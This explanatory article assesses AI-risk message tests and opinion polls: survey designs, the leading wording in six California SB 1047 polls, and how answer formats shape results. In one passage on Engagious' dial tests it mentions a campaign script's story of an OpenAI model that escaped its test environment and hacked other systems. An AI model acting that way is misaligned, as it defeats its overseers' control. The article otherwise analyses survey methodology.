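# How far AI risk message tests by advocacy groups and pollsters can be trusted

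## What AI risk message tests are and who runs them

A message test is a study that shows people one or more statements and measures how they respond, in order to choose what to say in public. Political campaigns routinely pay for such tests before they settle on a slogan or an advertisement. The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the professional body of American pollsters, counts them as legitimate polling. According to AAPOR (2022), a typical political test has between 400 and 1,500 respondents. It may use the heated tone of a campaign advertisement, but the usual ethical standards still forbid false or misleading statements and require fair treatment of respondents.

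AI risk message tests apply the method to statements about what artificial intelligence might do, such as take jobs, harm children, help somebody build a weapon or escape human control. Some compare rival slogans directly. Others are opinion polls whose results become the message, because a campaigner can then tell a legislator, for example, that four in five voters already agree. University researchers run experiments on similar statements, usually to study public opinion and only incidentally to help anyone pick a slogan. In the wider field, *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) drew on a database of about 1,800 survey questions from 218 studies, and the database stops at 2023.

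### Sponsors and their declared aims

The sponsor of a test is the organisation that pays for it and usually decides what to publish. Most sponsors in this field are fairly open about what they want.

The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), which Daniel Colson founded, seeks regulation to prevent catastrophes caused by AI. AIPI said in *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*, a release about a September 2024 poll, that it aims to shape public opinion as well as measure it, to build relationships with lawmakers through polling, and to "pressure lawmakers to take action". Less than two years later, AIPI's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) described the institute's work as independent research and polling. Both descriptions may be sincere, but someone who read only the later one would not learn that AIPI aims to influence the public and lawmakers.

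The Future of Life Institute is the nonprofit behind the 2023 open letter that called for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems. It says it wants to steer technology away from extreme, large-scale risks. It published Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 American adults. The Seismic Foundation is a marketing organisation for the same broad cause. It aims to use media to raise awareness, create urgency and encourage action among decision-makers and their constituents, according to *Seismic Foundation*, its entry in Idealist's directory of nonprofits.

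Opponents of particular rules use polls too. The California Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, opposed Senate Bill 1047, a 2024 proposal for safety requirements on developers of large AI models. The American Prospect reported that, just before the final floor votes, the Chamber promoted a poll showing more opposition than support. The firm Bold Decision conducted the poll. The document presenting the results, *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024), is addressed to "interested parties" and doesn't name a client.

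Two firms sell message testing. Blue Rose Research advises campaigns and progressive organisations on what to say and to whom, and says its name symbolises turning what is now red (Republican) blue (Democratic). Engagious offers to test, refine and validate a client's message, and quotes endorsements from trade associations and others.

A declared political aim is a good reason to read a survey's question wording closely, but it doesn't settle whether the wording is bad. ITIF, a technology policy think tank, takes roughly the view that such an aim discredits the numbers. Its *Polling as Propaganda* (2026) calls Blue Rose Research's survey on AI and the cost of living a Democratic Party messaging document and argues that every finding should be read in that light. ITIF is right about the purpose, since Blue Rose's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026) ends with a slide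 on which kinds of video raise support for Democrats. The slides also show AI rising faster than any other issue, but they rank it 29th of 39 in importance, a result that a firm trying to sell AI as a campaign theme would hardly invent.

Academic teams usually state a research question instead. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, asked whether talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does. But scholars and advocates sometimes work together. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience of a book talk at Harvard. Greg Kestin teaches physics there. Nate Soares gave the talk, co-wrote the book, and is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that advanced AI could kill everyone.

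### One message, seven designs

Suppose a campaign group wants a law requiring companies to prove they can shut down an AI system before they release it. The group is considering the sentence "AI companies may soon build systems that nobody can switch off" for its leaflets. Both the sentence and the results for it are invented.

The cheapest test is a plain opinion question. The pollster reads out a statement, asks whether people agree, and reports the share who do. In June 2026, AIPI asked voters whether they agreed that the risk of losing control of AI is serious and that Congress should ensure somebody addresses it; 84% agreed and 7% disagreed. Such a result can show that a statement meets little resistance, but not that it changes minds, since the people who agree may have thought so for years.

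A pollster can also put information or arguments in front of the question. Respondents read the leaflet sentence first, perhaps with a reply from the industry, and then say whether they support the law. If 66% do, that is a finding about people who have just read the text, which most of the public has not. Bryson Gillette's respondents, for instance, judged "Superhuman AI" after reading a description of it, which included the claim that many researchers think it could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks. Pollsters on both sides of the California bill likewise put arguments into their questions. This design can be useful because few voters have studied AI policy, and a bare question may measure guesswork. But it doesn't show how the same people would have answered without the text.

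In a forced choice, respondents pick between two positions. For example, they might choose between "AI companies may soon build systems that nobody can switch off, so the law should demand proof of control" and "AI companies can control what they build, and new rules would only slow them down". The result might be 61% to 24%, with the rest unsure. That would show only which of those two positions people prefer, and support for a position can change when the alternative changes. In AIPI's June 2026 survey, respondents preferred a temporary ban on AI more powerful than today's to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but preferred mandatory safety standards to the ban by 66% to 21%.

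In MaxDiff, short for maximum difference scaling, people repeatedly pick the best and worst of a few messages, and their choices yield relative scores. The leaflet sentence might score −12, where zero means that people picked it as best and as worst about equally often. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, ran such a test for the Seismic Foundation and its partners. They wrote eighteen messages on six themes and showed each of 1,063 Americans fifteen screens of four messages. Messages about jobs ranked highest and messages about existential risk lowest. Each message's rank depends on how strong the other seventeen are, so it doesn't show how well the message would do on its own.

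In a dial test, participants listen to a script and turn a dial, or move a slider on a screen, to rate it moment by moment. The result is a line showing the average rating, which for the leaflet sentence might start at 50 out of 100 and climb to 63 on the words "nobody can switch off". Campaigns like this design because it shows which phrases please or annoy people, and group discussion around the test can explain why. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of sessions in July and August 2026 with groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. The firm learned that "AI is making people dumber" got a weak response because people who used AI did not think it was making *them* dumber. A poll with fixed answers would probably not have revealed that reason.

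Unlike these five designs, a before-and-after survey tries to measure change by asking the same people the same question twice. If 60% support the shutdown law before they read the leaflet and 69% afterwards, the apparent gain is nine points. Kestin and Soares did this at their Harvard event. Of about 180 people in the room, 89 answered both times, and their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent disempowerment of humanity rose from 50% to 70%. The rise in the median overstates the shift, because respondents chose among seven ranges and the median could move only from the middle of one range to the middle of another. The mean rose by about six points, from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 people did not change their answer.

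The weakness of the design is that something other than the message may have changed people's answers. Outside news is an unlikely cause in a session of about an hour. Social pressure is a more plausible one. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people who have just heard a speaker argue for high risk may feel they ought to raise their number when they see the same question again.

A randomised experiment deals with rival causes by adding a comparison. The researcher randomly assigns people to read the leaflet sentence (the treatment group) or not (the control group), then asks everyone whether they support the law. If 66% of the treatment group and 60% of the control group support it, the treatment effect is six percentage points. The comparison also shows that most of the 66% support in the earlier design was there before anyone read the sentence.

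A test has to assign people at random to read the leaflet or not. If people chose for themselves, those already worried about AI would read it more often, and the leaflet would appear to have caused their worry. Pew Research Center explains that under random assignment the version a person sees does not depend on earlier answers or on any personal characteristic, so those things should not cause differences between the groups' answers. Random assignment can also test the wording of a question, in what survey researchers call a split-ballot experiment. In January 2019 Pew asked a random half of its respondents about the availability of "good" jobs in their area and the other half the same question without the word "good".

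Hoes and Gilardi ran three randomised experiments on AI risk in 2024, with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Each treatment group saw five news headlines about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, and the control group saw none. In the first experiment, the existential headlines raised people's rating of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 on a scale from 1 to 5, a real but modest effect equal to 7% of the scale's range. A poll showing 84% agreement cannot measure this kind of effect.

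Some studies combine random assignment with questions before and after the message. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants answered questions, read one of five randomly assigned packets of articles, and answered again. One packet, labelled "Doomsday", stressed severe, large-scale risks to society. Comparing the changes in each group takes account of where each person started. Blue Rose Research pools experiments on more than a thousand videos, but its published outcome is added support for Democrats, so a video about AI could do well on that measure without changing opinions about AI.

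### Three questions to ask of any result

The designs differ in how well they show whether people's answers reflect their views, whether the sample reflects the public, and whether the message caused the change. A study that does well on one of these can still do badly on another, and the strength does not make up for the weakness.

Whether an answer reflects a person's view depends largely on the question. AIPI's item about losing control makes two claims, that the risk is serious and that Congress should address it. A voter who accepts the danger but distrusts Congress cannot answer accurately, and the 84% who agreed may include many such voters or very few. Even a question that makes only one claim captures just part of an attitude. Dreksler and colleagues stress that what people think about something differs from how they feel about it, and that neither translates directly into what they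 do.

Whether the sample reflects the public is a question about who answered. One part of it is sampling error, the chance difference between a random sample and the population from which it comes. Draw 1,000 people at random, then another 1,000, and the two groups will not give identical percentages. For a simple random sample of *n* people in which a share *p* gives some answer, the usual margin of error is

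1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

With *p* at one half and *n* at 1,000, the margin of error is 3.1 percentage points either way. If a pollster repeated the survey many times, about 95 in 100 of the resulting ranges would contain the true figure. Because *n* is under a square root, the margin shrinks more slowly as the sample grows. AAPOR's *Margin of Sampling Error/Credibility Interval* (2023) notes that going from 1,000 people to 2,000 reduces the margin by only about one point, while a subgroup of 200 has a margin of 6.9 points. Weighting, which counts some respondents more heavily so that the sample matches the population, usually widens the margin. AIPI reports a margin of 4.2 points for its 1,007 voters, while the simple formula gives 3.1. If weighting accounts for the whole gap, the sample is about as precise as a simple random sample of 540.

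The margin of error covers only chance variation from sampling. It leaves out errors caused by bad questions or by people refusing to take part, and AAPOR holds that it does not apply to opt-in panels, whose members signed up to take surveys. The pollster Burns Roper, quoted in AAPOR's *Building trust through more realistic expectations*, called the figure "highly misleading" because most people take it for the total error.

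Engagious' summary is weakest on whether the message caused the change. In its July sessions, the script used warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei to support the case for catastrophic risk, and conservatives were not convinced. In August the firm replaced these with an account of an OpenAI model that escaped its test environment and hacked others, and it reports "a sizable persuasive effect". The new story may well have worked, but the August script also dropped the line about people getting dumber, added one about dehumanisation, and included an admission that AI risk sounds like science fiction. Because the firm made several changes at once and did not randomly assign participants, any of the changes could have caused the improvement, or the August participants could have been more receptive.

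Random assignment would have separated these explanations, but it doesn't make a sample representative. The textbook chapter *Experiments* distinguishes random sampling, which determines who enters a study, from random assignment, which determines what participants see. Hoes and Gilardi recruited through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. Their experiments are good evidence that the headlines affected those participants, but weaker evidence of how much the same headlines would affect people across the country.

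Experiments also have sampling error, which is larger than many readers expect because both groups contribute to it. If the invented leaflet experiment had 500 people in each group, the margin of error on its six-point effect would be about six points either way, so the true effect could be anywhere from about zero to about twelve points. Halving that margin would require 2,000 people in each group, or four times as many interviews to test a single sentence.

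## Leading wording: six polls on one California AI bill

Senate Bill 1047 would have required developers of the largest AI models to test them for catastrophic risks and take precautions. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced it in February 2024, both chambers of the California legislature passed it in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. In six polls of Californians between May and September, support for the bill ranged from 28% to 77%.

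A leading question favours one answer through its wording or the information that comes before it. People with firm views can resist much of this influence, but someone who has never heard of a bill has little else to go on, so a few words may decide their answer.

The simplest way to lead respondents is with a loaded noun. One pollster described the bill's enforcement as "orders from state bureaucrats", and another wrote that companies could be "held accountable by the Attorney General". Both phrases refer to state power over companies, but many people who dislike bureaucrats don't object to an attorney general. A pollster can also present only facts that favor one side. Before asking about the bill, one pollster told respondents that AI could create up to 11 million jobs in California within five years, which is more than one for every four residents, but told them nothing about risks.

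Leading wording is harder to notice when the description of a bill contains the case for it. If the pollster writes that a company "must add reasonable safeguards", a respondent who wants to say no has to oppose something already called reasonable. A question can also give only one side's arguments, often after the words "some say", with no "others say".

### The polls in order

The lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that co-sponsored the bill, commissioned the May poll, according to The American Prospect. David Binder Research interviewed 800 likely voters by phone and online from 18 to 22 May for its *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024). The firm described a proposal to make companies test their most powerful new AI systems for safety risks before release. If a test showed that a system could cause catastrophic harm, such as shutting down the power grid or creating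 biological weapons, the company would have to add reasonable safeguards or answer to the Attorney General. The description included the dangers and the remedy but no costs or objections. Support was 77% and rose to 82% after the firm told people more about the bill's core provisions.

AIPI, which favours regulation, surveyed 1,000 Californians online on 9 July. The toplines, *SB 1047 Survey* (2024), show that the question gave arguments from both sides. Supporters warned of cyber attacks and biological weapons. Opponents warned of red tape, companies leaving the state, and damage to small and open-source developers (those who publish their models for others to use). The bill had 59% support and 20% opposition, with 22% not sure. AIPI's press release, *California Voters, Including Tech Workers, Strongly Support AI Regulation Bill SB1047*, called this an "overwhelming majority", which overstates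 59% support. The question was much fairer than the one in May, though the opponents' argument accused supporters of "fear mongering", which may have made the opponents sound shrill.

Later in the same survey, AIPI asked whether respondents' legislators should vote for the bill, and only 47% said yes. Opposition also fell, from 20% to 15%, while the "not sure" group grew from 22% to 38%. Among people who took a side, about three quarters favoured the bill both times. So most of the lost supporters had become unsure rather than opposed. Two likely reasons are that the later question named the bill without describing it again, and that telling a legislator how to vote takes more confidence than approving of a description.

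The individual provisions in the July survey also got more support when the wording included their purpose. Safety measures "to prevent hazardous capabilities and risks to public safety" had 74% support. A new Frontier Model Division "to oversee developer compliance" had 53%, with 34% unsure. These are different policies, so the gap doesn't cleanly measure the effect of wording, but preventing hazards is easier to approve of than creating a new office.

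AIPI polled California voters again on 4 and 5 August. Of 1,000 respondents, 65% supported the bill and 25% opposed it. AIPI's release on the survey, *Poll*, focused mostly on amendments that Anthropic, an AI developer, had proposed. It described one amendment as holding companies liable only after catastrophic harm occurs, and the bill as enforcing safety standards before any potential harm. Respondents preferred the bill's approach by 69% to 17%. Few people would choose to wait for a catastrophe, so if respondents read the choice in roughly those terms, the wording made them unlikely to choose Anthropic's proposal.

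From 9 to 12 August, Bold Decision interviewed 1,005 likely voters online for the California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill. Respondents first read about Silicon Valley's history of innovation, the benefits of AI to consumers, and a forecast of $400 billion in investment and 11 million jobs, and then rated how important it was for California to lead the industry. Next, they read that SB 1047 would create a state agency "to determine how AI models can be developed", that it could cost small startups tens of millions of dollars in fines, and that "some say" such regulations would drive investment and jobs out of California. This description did not mention safety, which was the bill's purpose. Respondents were then asked whether they supported or opposed the bill "given everything you just read". Rosenblatt, the Bold Decision partner who presented the results, reported 28% support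 and 46% opposition, with 26% neutral.

Denise Davis defended the question for the Chamber, telling The American Prospect that it came directly from language in the bill and highlighted the penalties developers could face. The magazine replied that the bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, which was above the estimate for any model then known. A company that can spend that much on training one model is not a small startup in any ordinary sense. A fine for failing to "implement orders" is also quite different from what the bill provided, which was that the Attorney General could sue if a model had caused harm or imminently threatened public safety, and if its developer had also ignored its own safety plan or fallen short of the industry's best practice.

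The Chamber's claim about the agency was better supported. The bill provided for a Frontier Model Division at the time, as AIPI's own July questions show, and Wiener didn't remove it until 15 August. But a question that takes its words from a bill can still be unfair, because the pollster chooses which words to take. The supporters could have used the same defence in May, since the bill also contained a standard of reasonableness.

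Rosenblatt's summary states that likely voters "express great concern" that laws like SB 1047 would hamper innovation and harm jobs, but none of the five questions printed in the document asked whether people had that concern. The pollster supplied the concern, and 46% of respondents then opposed the bill. Some of them surely worried about jobs, but the poll didn't measure how many.

Wiener called the Chamber's item a "push poll question" about "a made-up bill no one is authoring". A Democratic strategist with no connection to the bill told The American Prospect that the wording was badly biased, and was surprised that it had produced only 46% opposition. AIPI's next poll, released in late August, found 70% support. The strategist thought it was much fairer because it at least tried to present balanced arguments. The poll opened with the same sentence as the July question, about safety tests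 and liability for catastrophic harm.

After this quarrel, AIPI wrote a poll with one of the bill's critics, Dean Ball of the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University. They surveyed 1,018 likely voters online on 13 and 14 September. Their first question listed the bill's requirements, including audits, a new state board and civil actions by the Attorney General. It then gave the opponents' argument that the bill could concentrate power in the AI industry by harming open-source AI, followed by the supporters' argument about cyberattacks and biological weapons. Of those surveyed, 62% supported the bill and 25% opposed it.

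The table sets the four distinct wordings side by side.

| Poll | What the bill would do | Danger mentioned | Cost or objection mentioned | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Binder Research, May | "test for safety risks before releasing them" | "shutting down the power grid or creating biological weapons" | None | 77% support |
| *SB 1047 Survey*, July | "conduct safety tests and create liability" | "cyber attacks" and "biological weapons" | "needlessly create red tape" | 59% support, 20% oppose |
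| Rosenblatt, August | "create a new California state regulatory agency" | None | "tens of millions of dollars in fines" | 28% support, 46% oppose |
| AIPI and Ball, September | "implementing safety protocols, conducting audits, and certifying compliance" | "cyberattacks" and "biological weapons" | "harming open-source AI" | 62% support, 25% oppose |

The two sides also got opposite results on whether California should act. Bold Decision asked where policies for safe AI were "best addressed", and respondents preferred the federal level to the state level by 51% to 25%. AIPI and Ball asked whether California should take the lead if Congress remained inactive, and 47% said it should, while 34% wanted only the federal government to regulate. Both questions are defensible. A voter could consistently prefer a federal law but still want a state law when no federal one is coming, and would then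 be counted in both the Chamber's majority and AIPI's plurality.

### Why the comparison is not a controlled test

The 49-point difference between 77 and 28 can't be attributed to wording alone. The polls ran over four months, during which the bill became a national controversy, with Nancy Pelosi opposing it and Elon Musk supporting it. The samples also differed. David Binder Research selected likely voters by their voting history and used phones as well as the internet, while AIPI recruited through web panels. The bill changed on 15 August, so people who answered in September were judging a somewhat different version.

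The closest pair of polls avoids some of these problems. AIPI finished its early August survey four days before Bold Decision started, and both firms finished before the amendments. Both interviewed about 1,000 people online. Support was 65% in one poll and 28% in the other, and it's hard to think of anything in those few days that could have lowered it by 37 points. The samples may have differed in some hidden way, and Bold Decision offered "neutral" where AIPI's July survey offered "not sure". Still, the question wording and the information given before it are by far the best explanation for most of the gap. The pair can't show which phrase mattered, because nearly all of the phrases differed between the two polls.

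YouGov interviewed 1,136 registered voters nationwide from 11 to 13 September for another co-sponsor of the bill, Economic Security Project Action. The group's *Registered Voter Omnibus* (2024) describes the bill in almost the same words as the supporters' May poll, and the result was 78% support, one point away from the May figure. Its *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024) presents the two results as independent confirmation of each other, stating that the national results "echo" the earlier ones (the 80% comes from a further question, which offered no "not sure" option). Two pollsters who use the same one-sided description can be expected to get similar answers, so the agreement is weak evidence that the description was fair.

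Compared with the question that AIPI wrote with Ball, the supporters' wording in May produced 15 points more support and the Chamber's 34 points less. These differences fit how the questions read. The supporters left out the costs, while the Chamber left out the bill's purpose and also misdescribed who would pay. But the figures are a rough guide at best, partly because a bill with 62% support has more room to fall than to rise.

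### What randomised tests have found

A split-ballot experiment removes the differences in date and sample. The best-known one on AI policy followed criticism of a YouGov poll. On 3 April 2023, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults about a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. It told them that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed a letter calling for a pause, and quoted the signatories' fear of "profound risks to society and humanity". In response, 69% supported a pause and 13% opposed it. Critics pointed out that the question cited only people who wanted a pause.

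YouGov responded to the criticism with a new poll of 1,000 adult citizens from 7 to 11 April, with three wordings assigned at random. When the question didn't mention the letter, 57% supported a pause and 22% opposed it. With the original wording, the split was 61% to 19%. When the question also included the critics' reply, that the letter overstated the risks and threatened enormously beneficial research, the split was 60% to 20%. YouGov concluded that wording seemed to have little effect, at least among the versions it tried.

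That is a fair reading, with two reservations. First, only about 333 people saw each wording, so the margin of error on the difference between two groups is about seven points either way. The test is good evidence against an effect of 20 or 30 points, but weak evidence for or against one of five. Second, everyone in the poll had already answered questions about whether AI might end the human race, so even those who saw the plain version had been prompted to think about extinction. This could have shrunk the differences between the groups.

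The same data include another comparison relevant to SB 1047, between two polls that used the original wording. Support was 69% on 3 April and 61% in the later poll. That eight-point difference is twice the largest gap between the three wordings. The first poll came soon after the letter, surveyed a slightly different population and asked different questions beforehand, any of which could explain the difference. Someone who compared the 69% with the 57% from the plain question would have attributed a 12-point difference to the wording, but its effect under random assignment was about four points.

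The pause experiment changed who was arguing but kept the proposal the same. An experiment in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) suggests that changing a fact about the proposal can affect support much more. Members of the public imagined working at a technology company ten years from now and coming to believe that its largest AI model had subjective experience. Randomly assigned groups read that there were safeguards, that there were none, or nothing about safeguards. Support was 48% with safeguards, 42% with no mention of them and 21% without them. Each group had about 250 people, so the drop to 21% is much larger than chance would explain, but the six-point gap between the other two groups could be noise. The topic is far from a state bill on safety testing, but the result makes it more plausible that a phrase such as "reasonable safeguards" could substantially affect support.

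Changing the wording but not the facts seems to affect opinion less. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, an experiment from the first half of 2026 with 815 people in the analysis, some participants read that nobody fully understands how AI models "think and make the decisions they do", while others read that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them". The researchers compared the groups on thirteen measures, including fear of losing control and trust in safety testing. When they pooled the two kinds of AI system studied, the evidence favoured no meaningful difference on twelve measures and was inconclusive on the other. By contrast, articles warning of severe dangers from AI left readers with a worse view of its effect on society and less confidence in safety testing. This finding is weaker because it rests on 97 people's answers before and after reading.

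These experiments suggest that the Chamber's question probably skewed answers mainly by claiming that small startups could face ruinous fines. That claim gave people new but false information about the law, and I expect it mattered more than calling the officials who would collect the fines "bureaucrats". Loaded nouns may still bias answers, though, because "bureaucrats" is an insult, unlike a verb such as "think".

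The pollster could have run a controlled test of SB 1047 cheaply by keeping one description of the bill and randomly varying its stated purpose, the size of the companies it covered and the name of the enforcer. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses a similar design, called a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between proposals whose features vary independently at random. One feature is whether a regulation would strengthen "people's safety against AI harms" or "technological innovation in AI". Because the features vary independently, researchers can estimate how much each contributes to the choice, which they can't do by comparing separate polls whose questions differ in many ways at once.

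### Questions written by opponents

AIPI and Ball worked together on a poll to try to avoid leading wording without running an experiment. Each side could veto the other's distortions, and neither could easily dismiss the result afterwards. Their poll found a 37-point lead for the bill, close to the 39 points AIPI had found in July and the 40 in early August. So AIPI's own questions had probably not inflated the lead by much, at least by Ball's standards.

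Those are one critic's standards, however. The main question included Ball's arguments about open-source AI and the concentration of power, but not the Chamber's concerns about jobs, fines and companies leaving the state. A question AIPI wrote with the Chamber would have been just as much a joint product and might have produced a smaller lead. The order of the arguments could also have mattered, since the supporters' argument came last, right before people answered.

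The same survey also shows that fair questions can produce different results even when both sides have accepted the wording. When AIPI and Ball asked whose arguments people agreed with more, this time including the view that law should focus on current harms and leave long-term risks to national government, supporters led by 54% to 28%. When they named prominent people and organisations on each side, it was 48% to 33%. The lead shrank from 37 points to 26 and then to 15. These questions asked somewhat different things, and names bring in party loyalties. But the release's headline, that 2.5 times as many voters supported the bill as opposed it, comes from the question with the largest lead.

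### Arguments for and against each proposal

The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation goes further by giving respondents a briefing, and then arguments for and against each proposal, before asking for their opinion. Experts from each side of the debate review the material to check that it is accurate and balanced and that the arguments are the strongest ones being made. The program explains this method in *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

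For *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the Program for Public Consultation surveyed 1,202 adults between 30 July and 7 August 2025. One proposal would require AI programs to pass a test before anyone uses them for important decisions about people, such as loans or hiring. Respondents read five arguments for the requirement and five against it, in alternation, and rated how convincing each one was. Then they saw the proposal again and rated how acceptable it was from 0 to 10. When asked whether they favoured it, 79% were in favour and 20% were against.

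Between 59% and 69% of respondents found each opposing argument convincing, compared with 77% to 84% for the supporting ones. The most convincing objection was that "Federal bureaucrats" would gain excessive power to shape AI programs. This is close to the Chamber's complaint about SB 1047, but respondents here were also given a description of what the tests were for and nine other arguments. Although most respondents found the objection convincing, most still favoured the tests. This shows that people can find an objection convincing and still support a policy. It doesn't prove that the Chamber's poll would have gone the other way with a fuller question, because the Maryland proposal is a different policy and a national one.

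The survey's briefing is supposed to be neutral but favors the bill's supporters. Before the first argument, respondents read that the government already requires tests for new drugs and that testing AI "would be similar". Drug testing is popular and familiar, and whether AI resembles a drug is one of the points the two sides dispute. The first supporting argument then repeats the comparison, and the first opposing argument has to rebut it with the claim that AI programs are "nothing like new drugs". This makes the survey less balanced than it appears from the five arguments on each side.

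The questionnaire also asks respondents' views on testing only once, after all the arguments, so nobody can tell whether the arguments changed anyone's mind or whether 79% would have favoured the proposal after a single sentence. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes a more demanding exercise that addresses this problem. In October 2025, 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado deliberated on the proposals in Colorado's AI act, and the organisers compared their results with those of control groups. This method is better for learning what people think once they've considered an issue, but it is far too slow and expensive for a campaign with a vote in two weeks.

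### When the question introduces the bill

All of this assumes that people already had an opinion of the bill for the question to distort, and many may not have. Bold Decision found that 87% of likely voters had heard "a lot" or "some" about artificial intelligence, but that doesn't mean they knew what a particular state bill would require. Respondents who first learn of SB 1047 from the survey have little to judge it by except the description. The May poll and the Chamber's poll described the bill so differently that their respondents were, in a sense, judging two different laws.

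A pollster can still balance a question, but only up to a point. They can describe the main provisions accurately, include a drawback and a benefit, and let an opponent check the text. But no rule determines which drawback to include or how many words to give it. Giving both sides equal space can mislead if one argument is much weaker than the other. It also doesn't resemble a real campaign, where one side may have far more money and voters may hear its case ten times as often. A balanced question measures how people react to a short, even-handed introduction, which is worth knowing but is different from the opinion they held before the poll.

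A better survey would first ask people whether they had heard of the bill, then ask their view of it by name alone, and then give random groups different descriptions. The first two steps would show how much opinion already existed, and the last would show how far it could move. The published SB 1047 polls support a more modest conclusion. Supporters outnumbered opponents by 39 points in AIPI's July poll and by 37 in its September poll with Ball, both of which described the bill's purpose and some objections to it. A legislator could reasonably have taken that as a sign that the idea was popular. But 38% of AIPI's July respondents weren't sure how their representatives should vote, even though they had just read arguments from both sides.

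## How the answer format changes the result

In June 2026, 86% of the likely voters in an AIPI survey agreed that there should be a guaranteed "off switch" for the most powerful AI systems. The question was one plain sentence, without the loaded nouns or one-sided briefings of the SB 1047 polls, and voters could answer agree, disagree or not sure. Two more questions in this format, both about keeping AI under control, drew 84% and 82% agreement. In eight other questions about government oversight of AI, support ranged from 59% to 78%. Voters may like off switches more than safety reviews, but the answer options can also raise or lower a result, even when the question is fair.

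### Agreeing with any statement

Acquiescence is the tendency to agree with a statement whatever its content. Some people do it out of politeness, and others because they have no view and agreeing is easier than thinking up an objection. Saris, Revilla and colleagues (2010), in *Comparing Questions with Agree/Disagree Response Options to Questions with Item-Specific Response Options*, refer to more than five decades of research documenting this tendency.

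To measure acquiescence, a researcher writes a statement and its opposite, and randomly gives each person one of the two. Suppose 40% of people believe the statement. If nobody acquiesces, 40% agree with it and 40% reject its opposite. If acquiescence adds *a* points to agreement with either version, 40 + *a* percent agree with the statement but only 40 − *a* percent reject its opposite. The gap between the two results is 2*a*, so a single agree/disagree question overstates belief by about half the gap.

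Cruz, Bouyamourn and Ornstein ran this test in August 2025 with claims about recent American elections, such as that Pope Francis had endorsed Donald Trump (*Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias*, 2026). The gap was about 12 points on Lucid/Cint, the marketplace that also supplied AIPI's respondents, and about 5 points on a higher-quality panel. A 2020 version of the experiment found a gap of about 15 points on Lucid. Halving these gaps gives an inflation of roughly two to seven points.

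YouGov got a similar figure in Britain with an opinion question. When it asked a random third of respondents whether they agreed that the government was not doing enough to help Ukraine, 22% did. Adding "or disagree" to the question for another third made no real difference (24%). But when YouGov asked the remaining third whether the government was doing too little, too much or about the right amount, only 17% chose "too little". Part of that drop may have come from the new middle answer, which people with mild views could choose instead.

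Subtracting seven points from AIPI's results would still leave 79% support for the off switch and 75% for the least popular of the three statements, so acquiescence probably didn't create these majorities. The seven-point estimate is rough because it comes from questions about elections and Ukraine rather than AI. AIPI's statement about Congress also includes a reason for acting, the "serious risk" of losing control, and the estimate doesn't account for the effect of that wording.

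In another YouGov experiment, including a reason and asking people to agree or disagree raised support for a position by 13 to 18 points. Asked neutrally whether Britain should withdraw from the European Convention on Human Rights or stay in it, 20% said withdraw and 48% said stay. But 38% of one random group agreed that Britain should leave "so that it can better control who comes in and out", and 61% of another agreed that it should remain so that everyone could enjoy legal protection of their rights. If AIPI's statement about Congress gained as much, support under a neutral question would be around 70%, which is still a large majority but not near-unanimity.

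AIPI could easily have checked this by giving half its sample a reversed statement, such as "Companies should be free to build powerful AI systems without a guaranteed off switch". Cruz and colleagues recommend randomising this way if a pollster must use the format, but they generally prefer showing people both statements and asking which is closer to the truth.

### An off switch of no particular kind

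Agreement is also easy to get when a term can mean several things. AIPI acknowledges that its question about an "off switch" did not specify a mechanism, and its report describes three possible ones. Governments could control access to the specialized chips that AI systems need. Developers could cut off users' access to a model or restrict what it can do. Or somebody could shut off a data center's power or network connection.

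Different kinds of off switch would require very different laws. A voter who imagines a plug in the wall may not want the government to license computer chips, but the 86% counts that voter together with people who do. The question also leaves out who would control the switch and what it would cost. The result is therefore good evidence that people like the idea of being able to turn AI off, but very little evidence that they would support any bill to make it possible.

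Dreksler and colleagues call artificial intelligence "a varied and shifting concept". In January 2023, Monmouth University described AI to Americans as "computers that can think for themselves", and 9% expected it to do more good than harm. Three months later, the figure was 48% on a similar question from Rethink Priorities (2023), a research organisation. Rethink Priorities thinks Monmouth's description may have made people imagine something hostile. Rethink Priorities also offered finer grades of good and harm, and 19% said the two would balance, compared with 46% in Monmouth's poll. The samples differed too, so nobody can say how much of the 39-point gap came from the description and how much from the answer options.

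### The option on the other side

A forced choice has no statement to agree with, so it largely avoids acquiescence, but the result depends heavily on the alternative offered. In AIPI's polling, a temporary ban on more powerful AI won 63% against no regulation but only 21% against mandatory safety standards, which AIPI calls guardrails. The description of the ban was almost the same both times.

The same people answered both questions, so at least 42% of voters chose the ban in one but not the other. AIPI sensibly concludes that the 63% looks more like opposition to having no rules than demand for a ban. Quoting only the 63% to argue for a ban would mislead people, as would quoting only the 21% to argue against one, since most voters would apparently prefer a ban to no rules.

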